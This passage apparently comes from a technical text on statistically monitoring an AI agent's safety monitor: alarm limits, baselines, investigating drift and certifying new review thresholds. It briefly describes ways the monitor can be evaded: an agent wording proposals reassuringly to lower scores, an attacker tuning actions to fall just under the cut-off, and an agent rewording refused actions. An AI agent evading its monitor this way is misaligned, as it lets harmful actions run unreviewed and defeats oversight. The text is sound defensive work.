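An alarm rule can have a long average time to a false alarm, called the average run length, and still be likely to raise one soon. If a rule has a 50% chance of a false alarm tomorrow and otherwise raises its first one in two years, the average is about a year. Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, therefore distinguishes the average run length from the probability of a false alarm by a set date and the probability of ever having one. An upper bound on the probability of ever having a false alarm also bounds the probability of one by any date, but a long average run length doesn't bound either probability.

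A company can also limit the chance of a false alarm in every period of a given length, whenever the period starts. According to *An Accurate Method for Determining the Pre-Change Run-Length Distribution* (2013), this is a stronger requirement than a long average time to a false alarm, provided the length of the period is suitable. It prevents a chart from raising very few false alarms in the first few months and very many later.

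The formula can also fail because the supposedly normal period contains real changes. *A Method for Detecting Life-Threatening Signals in Serum Potassium Level* (2016) applied a change detector to blood tests from heart-attack patients. At a limit that gives a false alarm after 180 measurements on average, the formula predicts a 28% chance of one within 60 measurements, but the detector raised an alarm that early for 39% of the patients who survived. At a stricter limit, with an average of about 1,200 measurements, the formula predicted 5% and the observed figure was 23%. The paper concludes that survivors' potassium levels changed too, but by less. An agent's record can have the same problem, since drift can occur in a month with no reported incidents.

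### Fifty agents, fifty charts

Suppose the company now runs fifty such agents for different customers, each with its own chart and its own 400 labels a day. With a limit of 5.9 on every chart, the company could get up to one false alarm a week (365/50 is about seven days). To return to one a year across all fifty, each chart must average at least 50 × 365 = 18,250 days between false alarms, so its limit must be ln 18,250 ≈ 9.8.

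The table gives the average delay, in days, after the odds of harm double for one agent, for different numbers of labels per agent per day.

| Requirement across all charts | Alarm limit | 400 labels | 800 labels | 1,600 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chart, a year between false alarms | 5.9 | 10 | 5 | 3 |
| One chart, at most a 5% chance in a year | 8.9 | 15 | 8 | 4 |
| Fifty charts, a year between false alarms | 9.8 | 16 | 9 | 5 |
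| Fifty charts, at most a 5% chance in a year | 12.8 | 21 | 11 | 6 |

Going from one chart to fifty adds only six days to the delay, because the limit grows with the logarithm of the number of charts. Labeling is the larger burden. Fifty agents at 400 labels a day each need 20,000 labels a day, and bringing the delay back to nine days would require doubling that to 40,000.

If the company instead divided its original 400 labels among the fifty agents, each chart would get eight a day, and detecting a doubling in one agent would take about two years. A single chart for all 400 labels would still detect within about ten days a doubling that affected every agent, but would probably miss one in a single agent. With so few labels, the company should run the overall chart and use separate charts only for the agents that could do the most damage.

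The limits in the table hold even if the agents' records are related, such as when agents share a monitor or act on one another's output. But alarms may then come in groups, so staff need to be ready for several at once.

### A wrong baseline can ruin the design

All these calculations assume that the scores were right at launch. In the next table, the limit stays at 5.9 and only the true harm rate at launch varies. The last column gives the delay after that rate doubles.

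| True harm rate at launch | Guaranteed average time to a false alarm | Average delay after a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25% below the scores | 70 years | 5 weeks |
| 10% below | 5 years | 14 days |
| As predicted | 1 year | 10 days |
| 10% above | 12 weeks | 8 days |
| 25% above | 11 days | 6 days |

Setting the rate too high or too low does damage, but people are more likely to notice frequent false alarms than slow detection. If a chart has raised no alarm for three years, the scores may be good, or the baseline may be so high that real drift barely registers.

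Even with a higher alarm limit, baseline errors can cause many more false alarms. With fifty charts and a limit of 9.8, setting every baseline 10% too low cuts the guaranteed time between false alarms from a year to about a month. If the company instead estimates each agent's baseline from two months of labels, the standard error is about 10%, so about eight of the fifty baselines will be at least 10% too low by chance.

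In the wireless study, short calibration led to early false alarms, sometimes much too early. The study covered 135 combinations of training run, signal strength, number of measurements and target run length. With 100 calibration periods, the average time to a false alarm met its target in 113 combinations. In the worst case, it was only a fifth of the target.

Most of the shortfalls occurred when the signal was strong, because the AI model's own errors, which were occasionally extreme, then dominated the measurements. In one training run, the researchers had also set the average too low. Estimating the limit from the observed extremes raised the number of combinations that met the target to 128 of 135, but the delay was typically 22% longer in the run where the researchers measured it. When they also used 200 calibration periods, all 135 met the target, although some only narrowly. With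 the longer calibration but the original limits, 123 met it.

A reference can also be wrong when there is plenty of data. Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj's monitor converts an agent's written reasoning in each run into 128 numbers. It compares the average of 500 approved runs with the average of the 100 most recent runs. To set the alarm limit, a team could randomly split the approved runs into two halves of 250 many times and measure the distance between the two averages each time. The limit would be the distance that only 5% of the splits exceed.

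Nila Narayanan and Nagaraj found that healthy simulated agents exceeded this limit about 90% of the time. This happens because the sample sizes differ. Random variation in the comparison is proportional to 1/250 + 1/250 = 0.008 for the two halves, but to 1/500 + 1/100 = 0.012 for the real monitor, which is 50% more. Because the distance combines 128 numbers, it varies little around its average, so a 50% increase in that average pushes nearly every healthy result over the limit.

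They solve this by imitating the real comparison. They repeatedly draw 500 runs and then 100 runs from the approved set, with replacement, and set the limit from the distances between the averages of the two samples. In a simulation with 17 agents, all ten healthy agents stayed within this limit, and the monitor flagged all seven that had drifted. The drift was large and the data were synthetic, so the simulation is weak evidence of how well the monitor would detect subtle changes. But it does show why a team should test its whole alarm procedure on healthy data, with the sample sizes it will use after launch.

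### English hospitals and American vaccines

Existing alarm programmes give some idea of how many alarms to expect and how many reveal a real problem. One of the longest-running is at Imperial College London, which has sent mortality alerts to English hospitals since 2007. It uses log-likelihood CUSUM charts that compare deaths with patients' predicted risks. Stafford Hospital had six alerts within the first eight months. They helped to trigger an inspection, where inspectors found "appalling" failures of emergency care.

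The programme has far more charts than the company in the example. It monitors 122 diagnoses and procedures at about 135 hospital trusts, which makes around 16,500 combinations. Imperial therefore allows each chart only a 0.1% chance of a false alarm per year. A 5% chance would produce more than 800 false alarms a year. Even at 0.1%, chance alone could produce up to 17 alerts a year, according to Cecil, Bottle and colleagues (2018) in *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*. Over about three years, chance would account for 49 of 255 alerts, or 19%.

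From April 2007 to October 2016, the charts produced 860 alerts, according to Cecil, Wilkinson and colleagues (2018), in *National hospital mortality surveillance system*. Imperial sent 654 to hospitals and withheld the rest, for example because they repeated a recent alert or involved very few expected deaths. The researchers then examined what had happened after 204 of the alerts sent between 2011 and 2013. The national regulator had pursued 154 of them:

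- In 106 cases (69%), the hospital found care that it could improve.
- In 38 cases (25%), the hospital thought that failings might have affected patients' outcomes.
- In 77 cases (50%), there were problems with how the hospital had coded its records, often alongside problems with care.

The share of alerts that were "real" therefore depends a lot on how "real" is defined. The 69% is probably too high, because reviewers who know about an alert are looking for faults, and the study didn't include hospitals without alerts for comparison. Another study it cites found avoidable deaths in every hospital sampled. The 25% may be too low, since hospitals were judging themselves. An absence of alerts doesn't prove good care either, because the strict limit makes the charts less sensitive.

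The alerts also took months to handle. The median wait between a chart crossing its limit and the letter to the hospital was 15 weeks, and the regulator's cases stayed open for a median of 23 weeks. With an average of 68 letters a year and three-quarters of them pursued, about 22 cases would have been open at any time.

Deaths fell after the alerts, but this is weak evidence that the alerts worked. In the quarter before an alert, the affected group averaged 3.77 deaths a month, compared with about two expected. The average fell to 2.49 in the next quarter, although most hospitals had not yet received a letter. Cecil and colleagues suggest that some hospitals may have acted on their own data, and that some of the fall could be regression to the mean. A chart is most likely to cross its limit when bad luck has added to any real problem, and the bad luck usually doesn't last. If a company tightened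 its cut-off after every alarm, harm would often fall even if the new cut-off had no effect.

Vaccine monitoring in the United States produced fewer alarms, and a smaller share of them were real. The Vaccine Safety Datalink used weekly data on 9.2 million people to monitor five vaccines, each for five to seven possible harms. *Active surveillance for adverse events* (Yih, Fireman and colleagues, 2011) reports ten alarms in three years. One led to a change in national vaccination policy, and the other nine proved false. The causes of the false alarms included chance, imprecise background rates, unsuitable comparison groups, coding errors, and changes in how often a condition occurred or how doctors recorded it. A stricter alarm limit is a poor remedy for the causes other than chance, because with enough data even a small bias will cross it.

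Vaccine researchers still use this kind of monitoring. *Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (2025) reviewed 18 recent studies, half of which used the Datalink. The method usually limits the total chance of a false alarm instead of setting the average time until one. As *Post-approval safety studies of vaccines in pregnancy* (2025) explains, each test uses up part of a fixed error probability, depending on how much of the planned information has been collected.

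People may report a problem before even a well-designed alarm detects it. Individual case reports from Israel and the United States first revealed that some young men developed heart inflammation after mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, according to *Recommendations to Enable Broader Use of Real‐World Evidence to Inform Decision‐Making* (2025). Planned statistical monitoring, including the Datalink's, then supported the finding. A company that monitors an agent likewise needs a way for users to report harm directly, and it should act on a serious report without waiting for a chart to confirm it.

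## Investigating an alarm before changing the threshold

A calibration chart uses only scores and outcome labels, so an alarm shows that the two no longer agree but not why. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that predicts whether a factory's parts will fail inspection. The model loses calibration when the factory changes its material supplier. The factory could recalibrate the model or go back to the old supplier, but the chart doesn't show which is the right choice.

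### Two updates that look alike on the chart

An update to the monitor might halve every score. Each day, 250 actions that used to go to a person would then fall below the cut-off of 0.02 and run without review. An update to the agent might instead make its actions twice as likely to be harmful without changing their scores.

| | Actions that run each day | Harmful actions predicted | Harmful actions that run |
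|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 9,500 | 38 | 38 |
| Monitor update | 9,750 | 22.5 | 45 |
| Agent update | 9,500 | 38 | 76 |

After either update, harm is twice as common as the scores predict, so a chart designed to detect doubled odds will rise. If the update was to the monitor, the agent is as safe as before, and the company only has to correct the scores or lower the cut-off to 0.01.

After the agent update, lowering the cut-off to 0.01 is a poor substitute for a repair. The 500 actions scored between 0.01 and 0.02 would go to a person, but 62 harmful actions a day would still run, compared with 38 at launch. If the company also recalibrated the scores, the chart would stop raising alarms while the higher rate of harm continued.

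In these two cases, the first two columns show which update is responsible, but they can also mislead. An updated agent might describe its proposals in more reassuring words, which would lower its scores without making its actions safer. The log would then look as though someone had changed the monitor.

### Settings as found and as left

Investigators can destroy evidence by fixing things too early. Nuclear plants avoid this with a routine for testing the instruments that shut down a reactor. Technicians first record the as-found setting, the reading at which the instrument actually responds. They then make any adjustment and record the as-left setting.

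Duke Energy's *License Amendment Request to Modify Technical Specification 3.3.1* (2014) contains the two main rules. If the as-found setting is outside a preset tolerance, staff must check that the instrument works as required before returning it to service. At the end of the test, they must reset it to within a small tolerance of the approved setpoint or declare it inoperable. The tolerances apply in both directions, so staff must also investigate an instrument that responds too early.

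The request concerns switches that detect low oil pressure in a turbine. Their setpoint is 800 pounds per square inch, with an outer limit of 769. A switch that responds only at 760 counts as inoperable, and technicians don't fix that by lowering the setpoint to 760. Duke Energy had a good reason for raising the setpoint from 45, because it was moving the switches from an oil system that ran at about 80 pounds per square inch to one that ran at about 2,000.

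The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asks for more evidence when a plant changes a setpoint. Under the NRC's *Notice of Availability of the Models for Plant-Specific Adoption of Technical Specifications* (2010), a plant that adopts the two rules must submit the calculations behind a setpoint's value and tolerances only if it changes that setpoint. The NRC's *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021) explains that plants had problems because they had not allowed enough for drift.

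For the operations agent, an as-found record would list every version and setting in use, along with the monitor's current scores for perhaps 1,000 stored actions. After any repair, the team would score the same actions again to get the as-left scores. Comparing new as-found scores with the as-left scores from the previous investigation shows whether the monitor has changed since then.

This tests only the monitor's software. An early draft of the two rules by the nuclear industry's Technical Specifications Task Force (TSTF) exempts purely digital components because their results should not change from one test to the next. A frozen monitor should likewise give stored actions the same scores every time, even if its scores for new actions have become badly wrong.

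### Tightening the cut-off during the investigation

To limit harm during the investigation, the company could temporarily lower the cut-off to 0.01, which would send the 500 actions scored between 0.01 and 0.02 to a person. If harmful actions really have doubled, reviewing these 500 would save a net 400 a day if reviewers catch every harmful one, but lose 300 a day if they catch only half. If the alarm is false, only seven of the 500 are harmful, and the company would lose 300 a day even if reviewers catch all seven.

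A slightly stricter cut-off therefore adds little protection here. If the early evidence points to one kind of task, it is usually better to pause that kind of task or send all of it to a person. Pan and colleagues recommend matching the response to the severity of the risk, from extra logging, through pausing and human confirmation, to isolating the system.

Tightening the threshold also removes the 500 highest-scoring actions from the audit sample, which is drawn only from actions that run. After a doubling, the sample would contain about 2.8 harmful actions a day instead of 3.2, and a team that looked only at the count could mistake the drop for a recovery.

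The company also stops learning what happens when actions scored between 0.01 and 0.02 run. To keep some of this evidence, it could let a random 50 of the 500 run as before, excluding irreversible ones. If their average probability of harm is 0.028, each costs 2.8 on average instead of the 2 for review, which adds only 40 a day.

A stricter setting can hide a fault. TSTF warns that an instrument set well on the safe side of its limit can drift abnormally far without crossing that limit. The task force therefore centres the tolerance on the setting in use. For the same reason, the company should keep comparing outcomes with scores, even if the actions that run are all well below the risk limit. It should also give the temporary cut-off an end date, or it may become permanent without anyone deciding that it should.

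### Seven possible causes, in order

The team should check the records first, because every later check depends on them. But if there is a sign of attack, the team should begin containment immediately, without waiting for the other checks.

| Possible cause | Pattern in the log | Check that could rule it out |
|---|---|---|
| Log or label error | Harm rises when logging or labelling changes; records are missing or duplicated | Recount from the raw records; relabel old and new actions together with the dates hidden |
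| Change in reviewers | Approval rates or decision times shift; the extra harm comes from one labeller or follows refusals | Give reviewers and labellers stored cases with known answers |
| New monitor version | Scores and the share of actions escalated shift suddenly | Score the same stored actions with both versions |
| New agent model | Harm rises across most kinds of task after a release | Run both models from the same saved states |
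| New mix of tasks | The extra harm is in new or growing kinds of task | Compare harm with scores within each older kind of task |
| Attack or misuse | The extra harm comes from a few accounts, documents or websites | Leave out those sources and see whether the excess remains |
| Change in the environment | Tool errors increase and runs get longer, with the same software and tasks | Repeat the same actions in a copy of the old environment |

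An investigation can start by checking what changed around the time the drift began. The last time the CUSUM was at zero before the alarm is a reasonable estimate of that date, but it can easily be off by several days. If a company updates something twice a week, some update will fall near any date, so timing alone is weak evidence of the cause. The evidence is stronger if the company releases an update to different customers on different days and harm rises for each customer after they receive it.

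Labels need especially careful checking because a few false positives can double such a low harm rate. Rechecking the actions that triggered the alarm would reveal false positives within hours, but it would not show whether labellers had become better at spotting harm. To test that, the team has to relabel old actions that labellers originally judged harmless. If labellers used to miss half of all harmful actions, 2,000 of these old actions should include about eight harmful ones.

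Reviewers can affect the audit sample even though it contains only actions that ran without review. An agent may respond to a refusal by trying a lower-scoring route, so a stricter reviewer can increase harm among the actions that run automatically. Investigators can see this in the log, which links refusals to later actions.

To compare two agent models, the team can restore states saved just before known harmful actions and run each model from them several times. If all the states come from the new model's failures, the comparison is biased against it, because the old model may fail from other states. The team should therefore include an equal number of states from the old model's failures.

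A new mix of tasks sets off a well-designed calibration chart only if the scores are also wrong for the new tasks. WATCH's two bettors, described earlier, help distinguish a change in inputs from a change in how inputs relate to outcomes.

An attacker who can see or guess the scores may adjust actions until they pass. The log might then contain 60 actions a day scored just under the 0.02 threshold and only 10 just over it, instead of the usual smooth decline. An agent that keeps rewording refused actions can produce the same pattern without any attacker, so the team has to read some of the runs to tell which happened.

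The environment comes last because it covers so much and is the hardest to rule out. Pan and colleagues describe a case in which a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. The technician's action is wrong, although no single component seems to have failed. They note that locating a fault from an agent's traces remains difficult, so some investigations will end without finding a cause.

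### Five responses and the evidence for each

| Response | When it fits | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the system | The agent, its tools or its security has a fault | The fault recurs in tests and disappears after the repair; harm returns to the predicted level |
| Recalibrate the score | A lasting and accepted change has altered what scores mean | No repairable fault explains the gap; enough new labels exist to measure it |
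| Move the cut-off | The score's meaning has changed, but the company can't correct the score, perhaps because a supplier runs the monitor | The same evidence, plus a calculation of the score at which risk now reaches 0.02 |
| Reconsider the risk limit | The loss from harm, the cost of review or the tolerance for risk has changed | New figures for losses and costs, or a policy decision; drift is not evidence |
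| Change nothing | The labels were wrong, or the team found no cause | Corrected labels match the scores, or all seven checks are clear and new labels match the scores |

Recalibrating the score and moving the cut-off are two ways to make the same correction. If harm is now twice as likely at every score, the company can double the scores or halve the cut-off, but doing both would mistakenly halve the risk it accepts. Recalibration is usually better because it also corrects the predictions used in the charts.

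### When the NHS recalculates its limits

English hospitals face a similar decision with their control charts. A chart's process limits enclose the range in which nearly all results should fall if nothing has changed. In NHS England and NHS Improvement's *Making data count* (2019), analysts may recalculate them only if the answer to three questions is yes:

1. Is the improvement or deterioration statistically significant?
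2. Can they identify a real process change that caused it?
3. Has it lasted for an appropriate number of data points?

The guide illustrates the rule with dice. The first 15 results are ordinary rolls, and the next 12 have 20 added to represent a successful new treatment. If an analyst recalculates the limits too early, from only four of the new results, the chart signals changes in weeks 22, 25 and 27, although the dice are still the same. The last three results come from a die numbered 4, 5 and 6, with only 10 added. An analyst who never recalculated would probably miss this decline, because results of 14 to 16 are still far above the original average of 3.5.

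The guide sets no fixed number of points. *Application of Statistical Process Control Charts Rules, An Art or Science?* (Bahuleyan, 2025) reports later advice from the NHS England team to wait for at least eight points, ideally 15 to 20, and to keep the old results visible beside the new ones. NHS Education for Scotland's *SPC charts* recommends at least 20 points when first setting the limits of the most common type of chart. If the operations agent's harm rate doubled, eight days of labels would give the new rate to within about 40%, and 20 days to within about 25%.

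The trade site iSixSigma advises staff to keep the limits when a process deteriorates for an unknown reason. If they can remove the cause, they should do so and keep the limits. They should recalculate the limits only if the deterioration is permanent.

Recalculating process limits needs care when safety is at stake, because the limits describe what a process normally does, not what anyone should accept. If a hospital's infections have permanently doubled, recalculating the limits can stop the alarms, but patients will still have twice as many infections. The company can likewise adopt a new baseline for its chart without raising its risk limit.

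### Reporting the incident and preventing a repeat

Every alarm needs an incident report, even if the company changes nothing. The report should give the as-found record, the result of each check, the cause if known, the response and the as-left record. User complaints belong in the same system, since they may concern the same fault.

Pan and colleagues recommend a failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system, a standard tool in reliability engineering. It treats each software or policy change as a repair and compares failure rates before and after. US nuclear rules go further for significant problems, requiring companies that store spent nuclear fuel to find the cause and act to prevent a recurrence (eCFR, *§ 72.172 Corrective action*).

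Good records also help with alarms that nobody could explain. If false alarms average a year apart, the chance of another within two months is only about 15%, so a second unexplained alarm that soon is a reason to reopen the first investigation.

### One alarm, two verdicts

In the earlier eight-day example, the CUSUM raised an alarm after labellers found 28 harmful actions among 3,200, compared with about 13 predicted. Suppose a second labeller confirms all 28, reviewers' decisions look normal, and the monitor gives stored actions the same scores as at launch. But just before day one, the agent got a new model and the company began using the agent for database migrations. While the team investigates, it sends all migrations to a person.

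In one scenario, the 28 harmful actions are spread across many kinds of task, and only one is a migration. The team restores 28 saved states from these failures and 28 from the old model's failures, then runs each model ten times from every state. The new model does harm in 190 of its 560 runs and the old model in 90, and the difference is clear in both sets of states. The company decides to repair the system by switching back to the old model, and leaves the scores and the cut-off alone. Over the next ten days, the audit sample should contain about 16 harmful actions if the switch worked and about 32 if it made no difference.

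In the other version, migrations make up 160 of the 3,200 audited actions but account for 16 of the 28 harmful ones. The remaining 3,040 actions include 12 harmful ones, as the scores predicted. The old model does no better on migrations, and the team finds no sign of an attack or a fault in the tools. About 10% of migration actions are harmful, and even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, about 6%, is three times the risk limit.

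This time the decision is to recalibrate the score for migrations only and keep the cut-off at 0.02. A person continues to review all 475 migration actions a day until the team has at least 20 days of labels. This nearly doubles the number of reviews and costs 950 a day, but letting the actions run without review would cost an expected 4,750 a day.

Doubling the odds for every score would have stopped the chart's alarm in this case too. But it would also have sent about 500 more ordinary actions a day to a person. A migration action scored 0.004 would still have run without review, because its score would have risen only to 0.008.

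## Choosing and certifying a new threshold

If the investigation finds no fault to repair and the company can't recalibrate the score, it has to move the cut-off. The risk limit stays at 0.02, so the company has to find the score at which the true probability of harm is now 0.02 and decide how much evidence it needs before using that score.

### The score at which risk reaches 0.02

A probability of 0.02 means odds of 1 to 49. If the true odds of harm are twice what the scores say, an action reaches that risk when its score gives odds of only 1 to 98. That score is 1/99, so the cut-off falls to about 0.0101. If the true odds are half what the scores say, the matching score gives odds of 2 to 49, and the cut-off may rise to 2/51, or about 0.0392. When drift multiplies the odds by *δ*,

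new cut-off = 1/(1 + 49*δ*).

If drift has also stretched the scores, the company can solve the log-odds function from the CUSUM section for the score that corresponds to 0.02. The combined drift in that section's table (*δ* = 15.8, *γ* = 1.5) gives a cut-off of 0.0117. The stretch on its own (*γ* = 0.5) gives 0.0004. A cut-off that low would probably send most of the agent's work to a person, in which case the company needs a better monitor more than a new cut-off.

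The company has to estimate *δ* from a small number of harmful actions. Over 20 days, the scores predict 32 in the audit sample. If labellers find 64, the best estimate of *δ* is 2, but the 95% interval runs from about 1.5 to 2.6, which corresponds to cut-offs from 0.013 down to 0.008. If they find 16, the best estimate is 0.5, which supports a cut-off of 0.039, but the interval runs from about 0.3 to 0.8, and its upper, more cautious end supports a cut-off of only 0.025.

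### Why tightening can come first

A lower cut-off can take effect the same day, but a higher one should wait for fresh evidence, even though raising the cut-off by mistake can cost less on average than lowering it by mistake. If the scores were right all along, cutting to 0.0101 wastes about 300 a day, like the needless temporary tightening described earlier. Suppose 200 of the actions that go to a person each day score between 0.02 and 0.0392, with an average of 0.028. Running them without review would cost 560 a day in expected harm and save 400 in reviews, a net loss of 160.

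A needless tightening is easier to notice and undo than a mistaken loosening. After a tightening, the review queue doubles overnight and reviewers complain, and a person can still approve a delayed action an hour later. A mistaken loosening adds a few harmful actions a day, which may take months to show up on a chart, and some of them, such as leaking a password, can't be undone.

The evidence for loosening is also weaker, because of the selective labels problem described earlier. Above the old cut-off, the company is extrapolating from lower scores, and the monitor may err differently at higher ones. The company can fill part of this gap without adding risk by labelling a random sample of the escalated actions. It can then let a small random share of the reversible ones run, to look for consequences that labellers could not foresee.

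### Why the data behind a proposal can't also approve it

The data that trigger a false alarm always seem to justify it. The company's chart for falling risk has an alarm limit of 5.9. It can climb from zero to that limit in 15 days only if the audit sample for those days contains at most eight harmful actions, compared with the 24 predicted from the scores. An analyst who estimated *δ* from the same 15 days would get a third or less and raise the cut-off to at least 0.058, even if nothing had changed and the low count was luck.

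*Post-detection inference for sequential changepoint localization* (Saha and Ramdas, 2025) describes inference after a detected change as largely unexplored. It develops confidence sets for when the change began and, in some settings, for its size. These sets account for the fact that the data determined when monitoring stopped. Such methods help to choose a candidate threshold. The simplest way to approve it is to use outcomes from after it was chosen.

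Comparing several candidates creates the same bias. Suppose eight rules each have a true success rate of 89%, and each is tested on a separate sample of 100 cases. The highest observed rate will average about 93%, so a team that needs 90% would see a comfortable pass from a rule that falls short.

The bias is less dangerous when the cut-off is being tightened. The eight-day example had 28 harmful actions against about 13 predicted, which gives a *δ* of 2.2 and a cut-off of 0.009. If the alarm has exaggerated the rise, the cut-off is somewhat too strict, and labels from the following weeks can correct it.

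### A procedure that separates alarm, proposal and approval

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, builds this separation into a procedure for revising formal rules, such as a requirement that staff respond to a patient alarm within a set time. An AI program proposes revisions, and a separate program called the governor decides whether they take effect:

1. A drift alarm permits a proposal, but the data behind the alarm don't count towards approval.
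2. The governor discards any proposal that changes the protected parts of the rule or goes outside preset ranges.
3. It selects one candidate and records how that candidate would have done on cases that begin after the selection. The old rule stays in force.
4. The candidate takes effect only when a lower confidence bound on its success rate reaches the required level.

Cases already in progress keep the rule they began under. Lanotte gives an example where the same events count as a success or a failure depending on whether someone changes the rule before the case ends. If one of the operations agent's actions scored 0.022 and went to a reviewer before the cut-off rose, it still needs that review. If an action ran under the old cut-off, its label belongs in the old cut-off's record, even if the label arrives three weeks later.

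Lanotte tested the fourth step on simulated candidates that had to succeed at least 90% of the time. Each of 1,000 runs supplied up to 6,000 fresh outcomes, and the governor checked after each one. The table gives the number of runs in which the candidate was approved.

| True success rate | Ordinary test, repeated without adjustment | Exact test, adjusted for repeated checks | Lanotte's bound |
|---|---|---|---|
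| 89.0% | 56 | 0 | 0 |
| 89.9% | 190 | 0 | 0 |
| 98.0% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Those 190 wrong approvals show that fresh data alone do not solve the problem of repeated testing, although they would do little damage because a rule that succeeds 89.9% of the time is barely substandard. The adjusted methods needed more outcomes to approve the good candidate. The median was 240 for the adjusted exact test and 1,461 for Lanotte's bound, compared with 54 for the unadjusted test.

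### Protected actions

The overall rate of harmful actions can be low even when the rate in a small, dangerous class is high. Suppose 95 of the 9,500 actions that run each day change account permissions, and 10% of those are harmful. If 0.4% of the other actions are harmful, the overall rate is still only about 0.5%, far below 2%.

The company should therefore name its protected actions in advance and require any new cut-off to pass a separate test on them. Lanotte advises choosing this class of actions for its importance to safety, even if a broader or narrower class would be easier to test. No one, including the proposer, can redefine the class during a trial.

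In one of Lanotte's experiments, every protected case failed and every other case succeeded. When protected cases were 1%, 3% or 5% of the total, a check of the average alone approved the candidate in all 200 runs at each setting. At 7%, it approved the candidate in 167 of 200 runs. Adding a separate check on protected cases blocked all of these approvals. The proposer was an ordinary prediction model and was not designed to deceive the governor. It ranked candidates by their expected average performance and had no data on protected cases.

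In the more realistic clinical example, a rule requires staff to respond to a low-oxygen alarm within three time units, and the proposed revision allows eight. The protected cases are the alarms that the hospital's protocol treats as critical, about a tenth of the total. Across 30,000 simulated alarms, the revised rule succeeded in 95.3% of cases overall but only 60.8% of protected ones. It passed a check of the average success rate after 3,321 outcomes but never passed the joint check. Lanotte chose the underlying success rates instead of estimating them from patients, so the example can't show how often real revisions have a high average success rate but fail in protected cases.

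The separate check can also block good revisions. In another experiment, protected cases succeeded 92% of the time, above the required 90%, but the joint check approved none of the 100 runs, even with about 10,000 protected outcomes in each. When protected cases succeeded 95% of the time, it approved every run, after a median of 4,177 protected outcomes.

### What the evidence costs

Lanotte allows a 2.5% chance of wrongly approving a first revision and divides it equally between the average and the protected cases, so each test has an error level of 0.0125. At that level, the bound can certify a 90% success rate only after 928 protected outcomes without a failure. If protected actions are 1% of the total and the company audits at random, it has to label an average of 92,800 actions to find that many, which would take nearly eight months at 400 labels a day. If it instead labels all 95 protected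 actions every day, it can finish in about ten days using less than a quarter of each day's labels.

However, a 90% success rate would mean that up to 10% of protected actions are harmful, five times the company's risk limit. Lanotte's bound is poorly suited to anything much stricter. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, in the simple form that subtracts a margin from the observed success rate. With *n* outcomes and an error level *α* for that check, the margin is

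√(ln(1/*α*) / 2*n*).

The margin is the same whether the observed harm rate is 50% or zero, although a rate near zero varies much less by chance. Shrinking the margin from 0.10 to 0.02 takes at least 25 times as many outcomes, and somewhat more here because repeated checks use a smaller *α* each time. An exact test instead calculates the probability of observing no harms if the true harm rate were 2%. For *n* outcomes, that probability is 0.98*ⁿ*, which falls below 0.0125 at *n* = 217.

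The next table shows how many outcomes each method needs if none of them is harmful.

| Method | To certify at most 10% harm | To certify at most 2% harm |
|---|---|---|
| Lanotte's bound, checked after every outcome | 928 | about 32,000 |
| The same inequality, checked once | 220 | 5,478 |
| Exact test, checked after every outcome | 141 | 917 |
| Exact test, checked once | 42 | 217 |

At 95 protected actions a day, 32,000 outcomes would take 11 months and 217 would take less than three days. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the exact test assumes that outcomes are independent and have the same harm rate, while Lanotte's bound allows each outcome to depend on earlier ones. The single-look test also requires the company to choose the sample size in advance and wait until it has collected that many outcomes. But the third row shows that repeated checking explains only part of the difference.

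A betting test can combine frequent checks with a reasonable sample size. Suppose a bettor expects protected actions to be harmful 0.4% of the time and bets against the hypothesis that the rate is 2% or more. Each harmless outcome multiplies the bettor's wealth by 0.996/0.98, or about 1.016, and each harmful one multiplies it by 0.004/0.02, or 0.2. The company approves the cut-off when wealth reaches 1/0.0125 = 80. This takes 271 outcomes if all are harmless, and each harmful outcome adds about 100 to the number needed. If the true rate is 0.4% throughout the trial, the test takes about 450 outcomes on average, or five days.

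Lanotte's procedure works with any sharper bound that has the same coverage, and *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (2024) notes that betting tests do better than Hoeffding-based ones in theory and in experiments.

Certification takes more outcomes as the true rate approaches the limit. If protected actions are harmful 1% of the time, even a bettor who guesses that rate correctly needs about 1,400 outcomes. The company can't certify the full rise to 0.0392 because actions just below that score would be harmful almost exactly 2% of the time, and no realistic sample could distinguish them from actions slightly over the limit.

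A smaller rise in the threshold is feasible. Suppose 70 escalated actions a day score between 0.02 and 0.025. If the odds have halved, about 1.1% of them are harmful, and a well-chosen betting test would need about 2,000 labels, which would take about four weeks to collect. The test has to use only these newly admitted actions, because averaging them with the thousands of safer ones would make almost any threshold pass.

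Even a sound approval covers only the period of the trial. As Lanotte points out, two systems can produce identical records until approval and behave differently afterwards, so the company has to keep updating its charts under the new cut-off.

### Learn then Test

Several general methods can set a threshold from labelled data, and their guarantees differ in ways that matter for safety. The method closest to the procedure above is *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021). The company lists candidate cut-offs, tests the hypothesis that each one's risk is above the limit, and certifies those for which it rejects the hypothesis. All the certified cut-offs meet the limit with at least the chosen confidence. If none is certified, the old cut-off stays.

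Testing many candidates would normally require a stricter error level for each. Dividing the 0.0125 error level equally among ten candidates would leave 0.00125 for each and raise the number of harmless outcomes each needs from 217 to 331. Angelopoulos and colleagues avoid this by testing candidates in a fixed order and stopping at the first failure. The operations company could start with actions scored from 0.020 to 0.022, then test those from 0.022 to 0.024, using the full 0.0125 at each step.

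The company can choose among the certified cut-offs using the same data, because the guarantee covers all of them at once. However, it must fix the candidates and their order before looking at those data. The method assumes that the labelled cases are independent and come from one distribution. Its default test includes a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality that accounts for rates near zero. For a clean record, this test needs the same 217 outcomes as the exact test.

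The original method uses a fixed sample. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes an adaptive version that keeps an e-process for each candidate, so a team can check the results after every batch and decide which candidates to test next. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) also keeps one e-process per threshold, but measures risk only among the cases in which the system acts. This fits an agent well. If the rate included escalated actions, it could look low only because the agent does little on its own.

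### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, offer a simpler calculation with a weaker guarantee. If the loss is 1 when a harmful action runs and 0 otherwise, the company chooses the loosest cut-off that satisfies

(harmful actions below the cut-off + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target,

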